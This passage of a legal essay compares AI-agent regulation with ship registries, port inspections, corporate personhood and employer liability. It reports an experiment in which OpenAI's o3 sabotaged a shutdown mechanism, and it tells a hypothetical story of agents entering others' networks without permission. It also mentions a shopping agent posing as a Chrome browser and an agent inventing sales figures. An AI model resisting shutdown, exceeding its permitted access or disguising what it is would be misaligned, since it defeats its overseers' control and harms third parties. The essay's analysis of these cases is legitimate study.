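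A ship needs a new survey after a major software change, and its certificate lapses if it moves to another flag. Its permanent number stays the same in both cases. Separating identity from permission in this way would suit AI agents well. An agent could keep its number when its operator replaced the underlying model, but lose its permission to move money until somebody had tested the new version.

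The requirement for a human master would be harder to apply to AI agents. One person can follow a ship that takes days to cross an ocean, but under the code, even adding a second ship to a control centre approved for one may require a new review. A person named as master of ten thousand AI agents could take the blame for all of them but could not supervise them. Naming a master also does not settle who pays for any harm. Carey suggests that strict liability may be the logical replacement for fault-based liability when no human is steering.

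### Flags of convenience

Shipowners can choose their flag. An open register accepts foreign-owned ships, and critics call such flags "flags of convenience" because many owners chose them for their low taxes and light rules. According to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), Liberia's ships could carry 447 million tons at the start of 2026, Panama's 350 million and the Marshall Islands' 318 million, together about 45% of the world total. Greek owners had the largest fleet of any country, yet ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag* counts only 789 ships under the Greek flag.

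Many open registers are well run. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, rates flags on 19 criteria, including how their ships do in port inspections. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registers each had at most one bad mark. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that a small country can control a large foreign-owned fleet if it uses reputable classification societies, cooperates with other countries and strikes bad ships off its register. He thinks control depends on the flag state's willingness to exercise it. If he is right, a small country could also run an effective register of AI agents, provided it removed dangerous ones.

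A flag may not show who controls a ship. Owners often set up a separate company for each ship, so that a disaster to one ship does not put the others at risk. If its ship sinks, a company may have nothing left except insurance. This also weakens the English rule that lets some claimants arrest another ship of the same owner, because on paper each ship has a different owner. South African law deals with this by letting claimants arrest an "associated ship" that the same people control.

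The *Erika* flew the Maltese flag, and its registered owner was a Maltese company whose shares belonged to two Liberian companies. Giuseppe Savarese, a shipowner living in London, controlled them. An AI agent's operator could cheaply hide in the same way by putting each agent in its own company. A useful register would therefore record who controls an agent as well as who formally owns it.

### Tankers under false flags

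Since 2022 a "shadow fleet" of old tankers has carried oil for Russia, Iran and Venezuela in defiance of Western sanctions. When respectable registers struck these ships off, some owners moved them to less careful registers. Others claimed flags their ships had no right to fly, or obtained papers from fraudulent registers. The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026) reports that the IMO's list of falsely flagged ships grew from 470 at the end of 2025 to 580 by about the middle of 2026. Some owners claimed Syrian or Myanmar flags for their tankers, though neither country runs an international register.

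The ship-tracking company Windward (2026) counted nearly 700 ships that changed flags between two and six times during 2025. Permanent identification numbers help investigators follow such ships, but some tankers have sailed under numbers stolen from scrapped ships.

A ship flying a false flag legally has no nationality, and Article 110 of the convention lets any country's warship board a ship that it reasonably suspects of having none. Schuler (2026), in *Western Seizures Drive Sanctioned Tankers Back to Russian Registry*, reports that navies stopped nine such tankers in just over eight weeks. Owners responded by moving their tankers to Russia's real register. According to Windward's *Russia Is the Leading Flag for Shadow Fleet Tankers* (2026), more than a fifth of the thousand or so sanctioned tankers flew the Russian flag. ICDS's *Under the Russian Flag* (2026) points out that the switch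 removes European coastal states' best legal ground for acting against them.

The crackdown on false papers drove many ships to a genuine register willing to shelter them. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho proposes that other countries refuse to recognise the flag of a state that knowingly protects such ships. He accepts that a flag state's knowledge may be hard to prove, and he has to explain why the *Saiga* decision does not rule out his proposal.

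### Ports as inspectors

Through port state control, countries can do much of what careless flag states fail to do. A foreign ship that enters a port comes under the authority of the port's country, whose inspectors can board it, check its certificates and equipment, and detain it until the owner repairs serious defects. European countries began to coordinate their inspections in 1982 under the Paris MoU agreement, and other regions followed.

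The Paris system chooses which ships to inspect by risk, based on a ship's age and type, its past detentions, its operator, its classification society and the record of its flag. Inspectors normally check a high-risk ship about twice a year and a low-risk one every two or three years. A ship with repeated detentions and a badly performing flag can lose access to every port in the system for months. Because the ports share their results, an owner cannot avoid the effects of a bad record by sailing from Rotterdam to Antwerp.

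This pressures registers as well as shipowners, because a flag's bad record brings more inspections for every ship that flies it. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* reports that Panama regained its place on the Paris system's White List of well-performing flags partly by dealing with risky ships before they reached ports in that system. Panama also tightened its checks on ships applying to register.

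Under port state control, a country can inspect only the ships that enter its ports. Shadow tankers avoid strict ports and often pump oil from one ship to another at sea. But a ship in normal trade must eventually enter a port where somebody can inspect it.

### How many agents are there?

An inspector can point to a ship, but pointing to an AI agent is harder. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows why with a story set in 2030. Your phone offers to speed up your home internet connection, and you tap "Yes". A future version of the AI model Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of the copies consult a GPT model, and a group of small, cheap Qwen models examines your router and nearby networks. Amazon's Alexa coordinates with them all and, twenty minutes later, reports that your connection can be 60% better.

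Three months later two FBI agents knock on your door. Your home has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's, without permission. You ask Claude to investigate. The Qwen models had consulted an outside mapping service called MeshBoost, and something that called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" had approved one of the connections. Nobody admits to running that agent. The Qwen models no longer exist, and everyone else claims to have followed your instructions.

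The number of agents involved is not obvious. The original Claude and its seventeen copies could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory. They also worked so closely with models from other companies that the whole team might count as one agent. Counting by company or by model would split up a team that acted together, but counting the team as one agent would make your household responsible for a mistake that MeshBoost may have made.

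Agents are even harder to count over time, because an operator can replace an agent's model, instructions and memory one at a time until nothing original remains. Philosophers have long asked whether the ship of Theseus was still the same ship after its owners had replaced every plank. Shipping law avoids this question by giving each ship a number that it keeps through repairs. But an operator can copy an agent with its whole memory, which nobody can do with a ship, and both copies then have an equal claim to the old number. Other agents exist for only a few seconds, so an investigator may arrive long after the operator has deleted them.

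### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two functions an identity system could serve. The first, thin identity, ties an AI's act to a human principal. With it, the FBI in the story would know who was running build 3847.20b. Banks similarly verify their customers so that investigators can trace a payment to a person.

Thick identity distinguishes one AI actor from another. Arbel and colleagues define an actor as a group of AI systems that pursues the same stable goals, however many copies or models it contains. They use the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why goals matter. Suppose Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change Betty's behaviour, so the law has to treat them as two actors. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will happily take the punishment while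 Betty carries on, so the law has to treat them as one actor.

The law can penalise AI agents themselves only if they have thick identity. Arbel and colleagues think such penalties are necessary because a user cannot foresee or monitor everything an agent does. They compare the agent to a Walmart employee who commits murder. If only Walmart were liable, the employee, who is best able to prevent the crime, would not be.

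The comparison is weaker than it looks because a developer can retrain a model and a user can take away its passwords, whereas Walmart cannot rewrite an employee's character. Strict liability would give developers and users a reason to use these powers. A penalty would also work only if the agent knew and cared about it, or at least acted as though it did. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents already change course when a method becomes costly or stops working, and that this is enough for a penalty to influence them.

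Arbel and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models treat their copies as part of themselves. The evidence is weak, because a warning that a model will "never run again" may change its behaviour for other reasons. But if they are right, deleting one of several copies would not be much of a penalty.

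Thin identity is usually enough for compensation. The defence contractor needs somebody who can pay, whether eighteen Claudes count as one agent or eighteen. Arbel and colleagues rightly object that the human behind the agents may be dead, abroad or judgment-proof, though requiring proof of insurance on entry would help in all three cases. They propose obtaining both kinds of identity through the A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run.

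### Numbers and signatures for agents

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a simpler scheme that would give an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could look up details such as its safety certificates or whom to contact if it malfunctioned. Chan and colleagues compare this with aircraft, where an identifier can lead to facts about both one particular Boeing 747 and all 747s. That distinction is useful for AI because a fault may lie in one agent's instructions or in the model that thousands of agents share.

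Companies have since built parts of such a system. In 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many of the world's websites, promoted a method called Web Bot Auth. It works in three steps:

1. An agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other.
2. The agent uses the secret key to sign its requests to websites.
3. A website uses the published key to check that the signature is genuine.

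OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests in a similar way. Such a signature shows which company runs the agent, but not which customer sent it or what that customer allowed it to do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, also from 2025, tries to show the customer's permission with a signed record of what they approved, such as a pair of shoes for under $100. Microsoft lets businesses list their agents in the same kind of directory that they use for staff accounts.

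Legal requirements are narrower. California forbids people to use a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to make a sale or influence a vote, but it does not require the bot to reveal its owner. The European Union's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk AI systems that records products and their suppliers, so it resembles a list of ship designs more than a register of individual ships. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to assess the risk that a model will escape their control. Arbel and colleagues note that the law does not specify how to attribute an escape when one model runs as millions of instances.

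A practical register could give one number to each deployment, meaning an operator's standing arrangement to use an agent for some purpose. Any copies or helpers the agent started would carry the same number with a suffix, much as a ship's lifeboats carry the ship's name, so nobody would have to decide how many minds were involved. In the story, all seventeen copies and the Qwen models would carry your household's number, and MeshBoost's agents would carry MeshBoost's.

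Build 3847.20b would then have needed a valid signature, which investigators could trace, before the other agents accepted its approval. Without one, the other agents should have refused to deal with it. The scheme would still not have protected the contractor's network, which let in anyone who used the factory-set password. It would also fail if a criminal stole an operator's secret key, as some tanker owners have stolen the numbers of scrapped ships. Arbel and colleagues point out that starting a new AI instance is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity, so a register would have to cancel stolen keys very quickly.

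### Who would be the port?

A register of agents needs someone who can turn unregistered agents away. Websites seem the obvious choice, and the digital collar would depend on them, but an AI agent can pass for a person using a web browser. A harbour has no such trouble recognising a ship. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that the company's shopping agent had entered customers' accounts while posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that the agent was acting for customers who had given it permission. To be sure of catching disguised agents, a website's operator would have to make human visitors prove that they were human, and many of them would object.

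Cloud companies could check agents before renting them computing power. The companies know who pays the bill, so they are well placed to supply thin identity, but they may know little about what an agent is doing. They also cannot control a model run on a private machine. Arbel and colleagues suggest that governments could impose rules at chokepoints such as computing power and access to the American market.

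Banks and payment networks are probably the closest equivalent to ports. They already have to identify their customers, they can refuse a payment before any harm occurs, and most agents that do business need to pay or receive money. They could require an agent's number with each payment and share reports of misconduct, as ports in the Paris system do. Without shared reports, an agent refused by one bank could try another. Strict banks would also lose customers to lax ones, so governments would probably have to set a minimum standard.

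Private companies would need limits on this power. Amazon, for example, sells its own AI shopping assistant and could profit from keeping a rival's agent out. A port inspector, by contrast, works for a government, and a shipowner can appeal against a detention. Under Article 110, if a navy boards a ship on a suspicion that proves unfounded, the owner is entitled to compensation for any loss, provided that the ship did nothing to justify the suspicion. An agent's operator should have similar rights, including a quick appeal, if a payment network refuses its agent by mistake.

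Some agents would still avoid every checkpoint. Two unregistered agents on private computers could trade with each other in cryptocurrency, much as shadow tankers transfer oil at sea. A bank could check them only when one of them, or its owner, tried to exchange the proceeds for ordinary money.

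## The company as a legal person

A company can sign contracts and sue, which a ship cannot do even though a court can sell it to pay a claim. A company can also own other companies, outlive its founders and run up debts that none of its owners has to pay. Lawmakers granted these powers over several centuries, at first under strict conditions, many of which they later dropped.

### From charters to registration

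Universities, monasteries and towns were corporations long before ordinary businesses were. Each needed a charter, a grant from the Crown or the legislature that set out what the body was for and who would run it. In 1769 the British Crown gave one to Dartmouth College in New Hampshire and let the trustees choose their own successors. After American independence the state tried to take control of the college, and the old trustees sued. The state had enlarged the board to 21, had its executive appoint the new trustees, and created a second board that could overrule the trustees on important matters.

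In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the college's trustees. Chief Justice John Marshall held that the college's charter was a contract, which the Constitution forbids states to impair. He also called a corporation "an artificial being, invisible, intangible", with only the attributes that its charter gives it. He thought immortality and individuality were among the most important, which let a changing group of people hold property and act as one, without transferring the property every time a member died.

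*What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021) criticizes scholars for treating the passage that calls a corporation an "artificial being" as a kind of talisman. The ruling that a charter was a contract had more immediate consequences, because states began to reserve the right to amend new charters. A legislature that gave AI agents any legal status would be wise to reserve a similar right, since it could not know in advance how the agents would use that status.

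American legislatures at first granted business charters one at a time. Later they passed general laws under which anyone who met the conditions could form a company. Justice Louis Brandeis described those conditions in 1933, in a dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Liggett v. Lee*:

- New York limited a business corporation's capital to $2 million until 1881 and to $5 million until 1890.
- Few states let companies form for "any lawful purpose" before 1875.
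- A company usually expired after 20, 30 or 50 years.
- All or most of the founders or directors had to live in the state.
- A company normally could not own shares in another company.

Brandeis argued that the states removed these limits because they were competing for fees. New Jersey offered easy terms to companies that did all their business elsewhere, and in the first seven months of 1899 it chartered 1,336 of them. New York relaxed its own law to compete. Brandeis called this a race "of laxity" and its product a "Frankenstein monster". He was defending a Florida tax on chain stores, so he had a reason to portray companies unfavorably, but the statutes he cited did change in this way. Shipowners choosing a flag put similar pressure on ship registers, and a state that sold legal status to AI agents could start another such race.

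England reached general incorporation by a different route. Hansmann and Kraakman (2000), in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, count nearly a thousand English joint stock companies by 1844. Some had thousands of shareholders, but in law they were roughly partnerships, and each member was liable for all the debts. From 1844 manufacturing firms could incorporate, though their shareholders remained liable. Parliament added limited liability in 1855. Under the Companies Act 1862, seven people could create a company by taking one share each and signing and registering a document called a memorandum.

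### Aron Salomon's boot business

Aron Salomon had made boots in Whitechapel, east London, for over thirty years. Four of his sons worked for him and wanted a share of the business. "They troubled me all the while," he said. In 1892 he sold the business to a new company whose seven shareholders were himself, his wife, a daughter and the four sons. Each relative held one share, and Salomon held 20,001.

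The price was over £39,000, which even a sympathetic judge called extravagant. Salomon received about £1,000 in cash and 20,000 shares, and much of the rest paid off the old firm's debts. He also took £10,000 in debentures, which are loans secured on a company's assets, so their holder would be paid before ordinary suppliers if the company failed.

The company soon failed. Strikes hit the boot trade, and public bodies split up the contracts that had brought Salomon most of his profit. He and his wife lent the company money, and he used his debentures to borrow £5,000 from a Mr Broderip, which he also passed on to the company. When the company missed an interest payment, Broderip enforced his security. About £1,055 would remain after Broderip was repaid. Salomon claimed it under the debentures, which left nothing for unsecured creditors, who were owed £7,733. Even the whole £1,055 would have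 repaid only about 14% of their claims.

The trial judge thought the company was Salomon's agent and ordered him to cover its debts. The Court of Appeal reached the same result by calling the company a trustee for him. The House of Lords overturned both decisions in *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897). Lord Halsbury found the trial judge's reasoning contradictory, because if the company existed, the business belonged to the company, and if it did not exist, it could not be anyone's agent. Lord Macnaghten wrote that a company "attains maturity on its birth" and is "a different person altogether" from its members. The 1862 Act required seven members but did not require them to be independent of one another.

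Salomon had not cheated anyone. He had been wealthy in 1892 but had to bring his appeal as a pauper. Lord Herschell added that "no one need trust a limited liability company unless he so please", because anyone could look up its capital and shareholders before giving it credit. A leather merchant could protect himself this way, but a pedestrian run over by the company's delivery cart could not, and neither could a stranger whose files an AI agent deletes.

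### The powers in the bundle

Salomon's company received several powers at once when it registered. Lawmakers have often granted them separately, as the table shows.

| Power | What it meant for Salomon's company | An actor or arrangement with less than the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Owning property | The boots belonged to the company and not to Salomon | Trading software, which can bind a firm but owns nothing |
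| Making contracts | The company itself owed the suppliers | An infant, who can own a house but needs someone else to sign |
| Suing and being sued | The liquidator could bring a claim in the company's name | A ship, which could be sued but could not sue |
| Perpetual existence | The company would have survived Salomon's death | Early American companies, which expired after a set period |
| Limited liability | Salomon did not have to pay the £7,733 | English companies between 1844 and 1855 |

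Scherer (2016), in *If AI Systems Can Be “Persons,” What Rights Should They Have*, regards the ability to sue and be sued (the third row) as the minimum for a legal person. He also notes that an AI system with its own assets would give victims an obvious source of compensation. That holds only if someone makes sure the assets exist.

### Whose creditors can take what

According to Hansmann and Kraakman, a company's most useful feature is that it separates its own assets from those of its owners. This separation, which they call asset partitioning, limits the claims that each side's creditors can make on the other's assets.

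Suppose a bakery company has £300,000 in assets and owes a flour supplier £200,000. Ann owns 40% of the shares. She has £100,000 of her own but owes a bank £500,000 from a failed property deal. The bank can take her savings and her shares. The supplier has first claim on the bakery's assets, so the shares are worth about £40,000, which is 40% of the £100,000 left after the supplier is paid. The bank cannot seize the bakery's ovens, and with only 40% of the shares it generally cannot force the company to close. These limits protect the company from its owners' creditors. Hansmann and Kraakman called this protection "affirmative asset partitioning", and Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire later renamed it "entity shielding".

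Now suppose that Ann has no debts but the bakery loses most of its money. It has £50,000 left and owes the supplier £200,000. The supplier loses £150,000 and cannot recover it from Ann's savings, because her liability is limited.

Limited liability is better known, but Hansmann and Kraakman think entity shielding matters more because owners could not realistically create it by contract. Every personal creditor of every owner, present and future, would have to agree to let the firm's creditors be paid first from the firm's assets. Limited liability needs only a clause in the firm's contracts, and before 1855 English firms used such clauses with some success. Ricks (2016), in *Organizational Law As Commitment Device*, calls asset partitioning the dominant theory of company law among business law scholars.

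A group of companies can also divide its assets internally. Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a firm that runs hotels and oil fields. If each business is a separate company, a linen supplier has to assess only the hotels, so it can offer better terms. A firm with one AI agent that buys stationery and another that trades shares could separate their funds for the same reason. However, the owner might empty one fund into the other when trouble approaches. Hansmann and colleagues stress that partitioning works only if creditors and owners can tell which assets belong to the firm and can enforce the separation. For AI agents, an unalterable record of every transfer would help a court recover money that had gone to the wrong fund.

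Neither argument for partitioning applies well to accident victims, who, like the fisherman in a collision, did not choose to deal with the firm. Hansmann and Kraakman consider limited liability towards such victims "of very dubious efficiency". They suggest making shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings. If a company caused $100 million of harm that it could not pay for, someone with 5% of the shares would owe $5 million. California applied a rule of this kind to all corporate debts from 1849 to 1931.

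Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Part 2)*, argues for extending limited liability to AI. He expects that developers who are liable for everything a system learns after its sale will restrict how much it can learn. Treating the system as a separate person, with a cap on what its designers and owners could owe, might remove their fear of liability, as the company did for investors. But a developer can retrain its model, whereas a typical shareholder in a large company cannot rewrite the company's procedures, so a cap would weaken the incentives of the party best able to prevent harm.

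Legislators can grant entity shielding without limited liability, as they have for ordinary American partnerships. An AI agent's fund could work the same way. The operator's personal creditors could not take money from it, but the operator would still be liable for any claims the fund could not cover.

### Limits on what a company may do

#### The railway carriage company that bought a railway

Early companies could act only for the purposes in their charters, and English judges applied the same limit to registered companies. The Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company's memorandum allowed it to make and sell railway carriages and equipment and to work as mechanical engineers and general contractors. Its directors bought the right to build a railway in Belgium and hired a contractor named Riche to build it. The company later abandoned the deal, and Riche sued.

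Riche lost in the House of Lords, which held in *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Co v Riche* (1875) that a contract outside the purposes stated in a company's memorandum was void from the start, and that even a unanimous shareholder vote could not make it valid. Lawyers call such an act ultra vires, Latin for "beyond the powers".

The rule was meant to protect investors and lenders, who had put money into a railway carriage business and did not want it spent on a Belgian railway. But the loss often fell on outsiders like Riche, because the law presumed that anyone dealing with a company had read its memorandum. Companies also easily avoided the rule by listing a wide range of businesses in the memorandum. Under the Companies Act 2006, an English company may do anything lawful unless its constitution restricts it. Such a restriction generally does not invalidate a contract with an outsider,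 but directors who ignore it are still liable to the company.

A similar limit might work better for AI agents. Checking a company's powers once meant finding a document and interpreting phrases such as "general contractors". A payment network could check every transaction against an agent's spending limit and refuse any payment that broke it before anyone relied on the payment. This would work well for a limit such as "no more than £500, and only for office supplies", but would do much less to enforce an instruction such as "act in the customer's interest".

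#### Directors and accounts

As the purposes of companies widened, the law relied more on the people who ran them. Directors owe the company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. A director who carelessly approves a ruinous purchase may have to compensate the company, and one who secretly buys land the company wanted may have to hand over the profit. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that firms could write these duties into managers' contracts if company law did not supply them.

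Managers' duties rest on the assumption that a manager has money or a career to lose. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human. English law lets one company sit on another's board but requires at least one human director. So a firm may let an AI agent prepare every decision, but a human must still take responsibility for the board's work.

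Companies must also publish information. An English company files accounts and the names of its directors on a public register, where Lord Herschell's cautious creditor can read them. Hansmann and Kraakman think better accounting, disclosure and credit ratings help explain why full limited liability spread to so many kinds of firm, because outsiders could see more easily whether the owners were draining a company's assets. Accounts are probably the easiest of these controls to apply to AI agents, since software can record each payment as it happens. Someone independent would still have to check that the record was complete.

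### Ten companies and twenty taxis

Some New York taxi owners showed how far the separation of assets could go. In *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (1958), the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, described a fleet of 300 taxis divided among 150 companies. The companies had the same officers, and the same mechanics, dispatchers and bookkeepers apparently served every taxi. Each company owned two taxis worth $2,300 apiece and had filed a bond that paid at most $5,000 to any one injured person. The fleet's claims staff said they could not offer the victim in the case more than $3,500 because there was so little to collect.

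In 1962 a taxi ran down John Walkovszky in New York City and severely injured him. The taxi belonged to the Seon Cab Corporation, which had two taxis and, it seems, only the $10,000 of insurance that the law required for each. William Carlton was a shareholder in Seon and nine similar companies. Walkovszky alleged that the ten companies operated as a single business, sharing finance, supplies, repairs, employees and garages. He sued the driver, all ten companies and their shareholders, including Carlton.

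Carlton asked the courts to dismiss the claim against him, so the judges had to decide whether he would be liable if the allegations were true. New York's highest court ruled for him by five votes to two in *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, with Judge Stanley Fuld (1966) writing for the majority. Fuld distinguished between two allegations. If the ten companies were really one enterprise, Walkovszky could collect from the other nine. To reach Carlton's own money, Walkovszky had to show that Carlton was doing business personally and using the companies as dummies, for example by moving his own funds in and out of them as he pleased. Walkovszky had made the first allegation in detail but not the second.

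Fuld refused to hold Carlton personally liable merely because his companies had few assets and only the minimum insurance of $10,000. He pointed out that thousands of drivers owned a single taxi through a company with the same cover, and that this reasoning would make them personally liable too. If the minimum was too low, he thought the legislature should raise it.

Judge Kenneth Keating, dissenting, thought the owners had deliberately kept the companies poor. A fleet that ran 24 hours a day was bound to injure people, yet the owners took out its income. The taxis appeared to be mortgaged, and creditors could not seize the medallions, the city's licences to operate a taxi, which were apparently the most valuable assets. Keating would have made active shareholders in such a business liable if they had set it up with too little capital to cover the accidents that were certain to happen. He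 would have spared owners whose companies earned too little to buy more insurance, which largely answers Fuld's worry about the single-taxi drivers.

Walkovszky rewrote his complaint, and the New York Appellate Division let the new version proceed against Carlton in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1968). The ruling did not change the 1966 principle that owners may divide a business into small companies and that carrying only minimum insurance does not by itself make them personally liable.

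Keating had the better argument about incentives, and Fuld had a fair point about who should set the amount. A judge who decides after an accident that $10,000 was too little gives owners no figure to plan for. But a legislature that sets a fixed minimum has to keep revising it. The problem of owners dividing a fleet among companies would be worse with AI agents, since an operator would not have to buy two taxis for each new company. A legislature could set the required cover for everything one operator controls, so that dividing the agents among companies would save nothing.

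### When courts reach the owners

A court "pierces the corporate veil" when it makes owners pay a company's debts. American courts do so mainly when an owner has used the company to deceive people or has treated its money as his own. Having too little capital is usually one factor among several, although some courts give it more weight. In *Minton v. Cavaney*, a girl drowned in a public swimming pool run by a company that never had substantial assets. California's highest court held that someone who had helped to set up and run the company could be personally liable.

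English courts are stricter about piercing the veil. Since *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), they have generally done so only when someone uses a company to escape a legal duty they already have. They would not pierce it in Carlton's case, because he set up his companies before the accident, when he owed Walkovszky nothing.

In a 1991 study, the American law professor Robert Thompson examined about 1,600 reported American decisions. The courts had pierced the veil in about 40% of them, but never to hold shareholders of a publicly traded company liable. Claimants succeeded in about 42% of contract cases but only 31% of cases about injuries and other wrongs. One would expect the reverse, since a lender can demand a personal guarantee and an accident victim cannot. A larger study by Peter Oh in 2010 put the overall rate at nearly half and did not find that accident victims did worse.

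These figures cover only disputes that reached a reported decision, so they do not mean that an owner faces a 40% risk. Many victims settle, or never sue because they expect to lose. Veil piercing also comes only after years of argument about how somebody ran a company. An operator who tops up an AI agent's account when it needs to spend and empties it every evening would be a good candidate for veil piercing, but the victim would first have to obtain the records and pay a lawyer to go through them.

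### The people inside the company

All these controls depend on people. A court can question a company's directors under oath, shareholders can dismiss them, and a judge can ban them from running companies or, if they commit a crime, send them to prison. Scherer sees this as the main difference between companies and AI systems. With a company, he writes, we can reassure ourselves that "humans are pulling the levers". We would lose that reassurance if the law recognised an AI system as a person.

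Other writers think that legal personhood has never needed a mind. Kurki uses the name "Anything-Goes View" for the idea that the law can make virtually anything a person. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen held that a legal person was simply a set of rights and duties, and that even a human being's legal personality was distinct from the human being. Hansmann and Kraakman define a legal entity by its functions. It needs designated managers who can commit it to contracts, and a pool of assets to back its promises. Salomon's company fits this view well, because it became a complete legal person when the registrar entered it, before it had done anything.

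The two positions address different questions. The practical view shows that a legislature could make an AI agent a legal person without first deciding whether it thinks or feels, but not that doing so would be safe. Hansmann and Kraakman's definition includes managers, and until now managers have been human. Unlike an infant, a company can manage its affairs and answer for its conduct, but only because adults act for it. An AI agent might make its own decisions with no people inside it for a court to question or punish.

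But human managers are not enough by themselves. Carlton was easy to find and sue, but Walkovszky's first complaint against him still failed. Hansmann and Kraakman mention criminal penalties and public shaming of managers or owners as other ways to make a firm keep its promises, but consider them poor substitutes for assets that creditors can seize. If an AI agent received the powers of a company with no people in it, the agent's creditors and victims would depend almost entirely on such assets. The legislature would then have to require enough money to cover the harm that the business could be expected to cause, which New York's legislature failed to do for taxis.

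## Who answers for an employee, and for an AI agent today

A company acts through people, so the law had to decide which of their wrongs the company should pay for and which should make it guilty of a crime. Several scholars would treat an AI agent as the law treats an employee. Courts have started to decide cases about software that communicates or makes decisions for a firm, and in November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a break-in that no human had ordered.

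### When an employer pays

An American employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit "while acting within the scope of their employment", according to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, another summary of case law by the American Law Institute. Lawyers call this rule respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". English law has a similar rule. The victim must prove that the employee did something legally wrong, such as driving carelessly, and that the wrong was closely enough connected with the job, but need not prove that the employer did anything wrong.

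An employer can be liable for harm an employee causes while doing the job, even if the employee was breaking the employer's rules. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver swung across the road to block a rival's bus and overturned it. The company had given its drivers written orders not to race or obstruct other buses, but it was still liable because the driver had been trying to win passengers for it.

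An employer may not be liable, however, when an employee acts on a personal grudge. Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, resented a disciplinary warning. In 2014 he posted online the payroll details of almost 100,000 colleagues, which he had received as part of his job. The UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that Morrisons did not have to compensate the staff, because Skelton had been pursuing a vendetta against the company.

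An employer can also be liable for its own carelessness, which *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) divides into negligent hiring and negligent supervision. A victim may be able to sue for this carelessness as well as for the employee's wrong.

Judges usually give three reasons for making a blameless employer pay. The employer can choose, train and dismiss its staff, so it can prevent some accidents. It profits from their work, so it should also bear the losses. And it can usually pay or insure, while an employee such as a van driver can't. *AI Entities as AI Agents* (Lior, 2020) quotes the political theorist Harold Laski, who wrote in 1916 that an employer's liability was "the most valuable check in the conduct of social life". No single reason explains the whole rule. A hospital pays for a surgeon's mistakes even though it cannot tell the surgeon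 exactly where to cut, and if ability to pay were enough, any rich bystander would be liable.

### How a company commits a crime

Judges long doubted that a company could commit a crime, since it has no mind and so cannot intend anything. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that view as an "old and exploded doctrine" in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The railroad's traffic managers had given sugar shippers an illegal discount of five cents per hundred pounds on freight from New York to Detroit. A federal statute treated such acts by employees as the railroad's own, and the trial court fined the railroad $108,000. The railroad objected that the fine punished innocent shareholders, but the Supreme Court upheld it.

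Federal courts now generally convict a company if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. In 1972 an appeals court upheld the conviction of the Hilton hotel company over an illegal boycott, even though a manager had told the employee involved not to take part. The employee, a purchasing agent in Portland, had threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not help pay to attract conventions to the city.

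Sometimes no single employee knows enough to be guilty. A customer of the Bank of New England withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on each of 31 occasions, using several smaller cheques each time, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jury to add together what different employees knew, an approach lawyers call the collective knowledge theory. An appeals court approved it in 1987, and the bank had to pay a fine of $1.24 million. Other courts have been wary of the theory. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let the government prove a contractor's knowledge of fraud by combining pieces of innocent knowledge from different employees.

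English judges made companies much harder to convict. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco shop in Cheshire advertised washing powder at 2s 11d, ran out of the cheap packets and charged a customer 3s 11d. The shop's manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco had a defence if "another person" was at fault and the company had taken proper care. The House of Lords held that the manager, who ran one of several hundred shops, counted as "another person". Only the people who directed the company, such as its board, counted as the company itself. The rule favoured large companies, because their directors are rarely in the shops.

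Parliament has since widened it. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company is guilty of fraud, bribery or another listed economic crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority. In 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend this rule to crimes in general. A large company can also be guilty of failing to prevent a fraud that an employee or agent commits for its benefit, unless it had reasonable safeguards.

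These rules all begin with a human offender. The 2023 Act defines a senior manager as an "individual" with a significant role in running the business, so an AI agent cannot be one, however much of the business it runs. If an agent invents sales figures for a lender and nobody at the firm knows, an English prosecutor may find no senior manager who committed the offence. An American prosecutor could combine what several employees knew, but might still find that none of them had committed the fraud.

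### Can an AI agent do anything wrong?

The same gap appears in civil claims. If a retailer's clerk carelessly wipes a supplier's database, the clerk has broken a legal duty and the retailer pays. But if the retailer's AI ordering agent wipes it, the retailer could argue that nobody has broken a duty. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that the law imposes duties on persons, so at present AI agents, much like cows, have no legal duties to obey.

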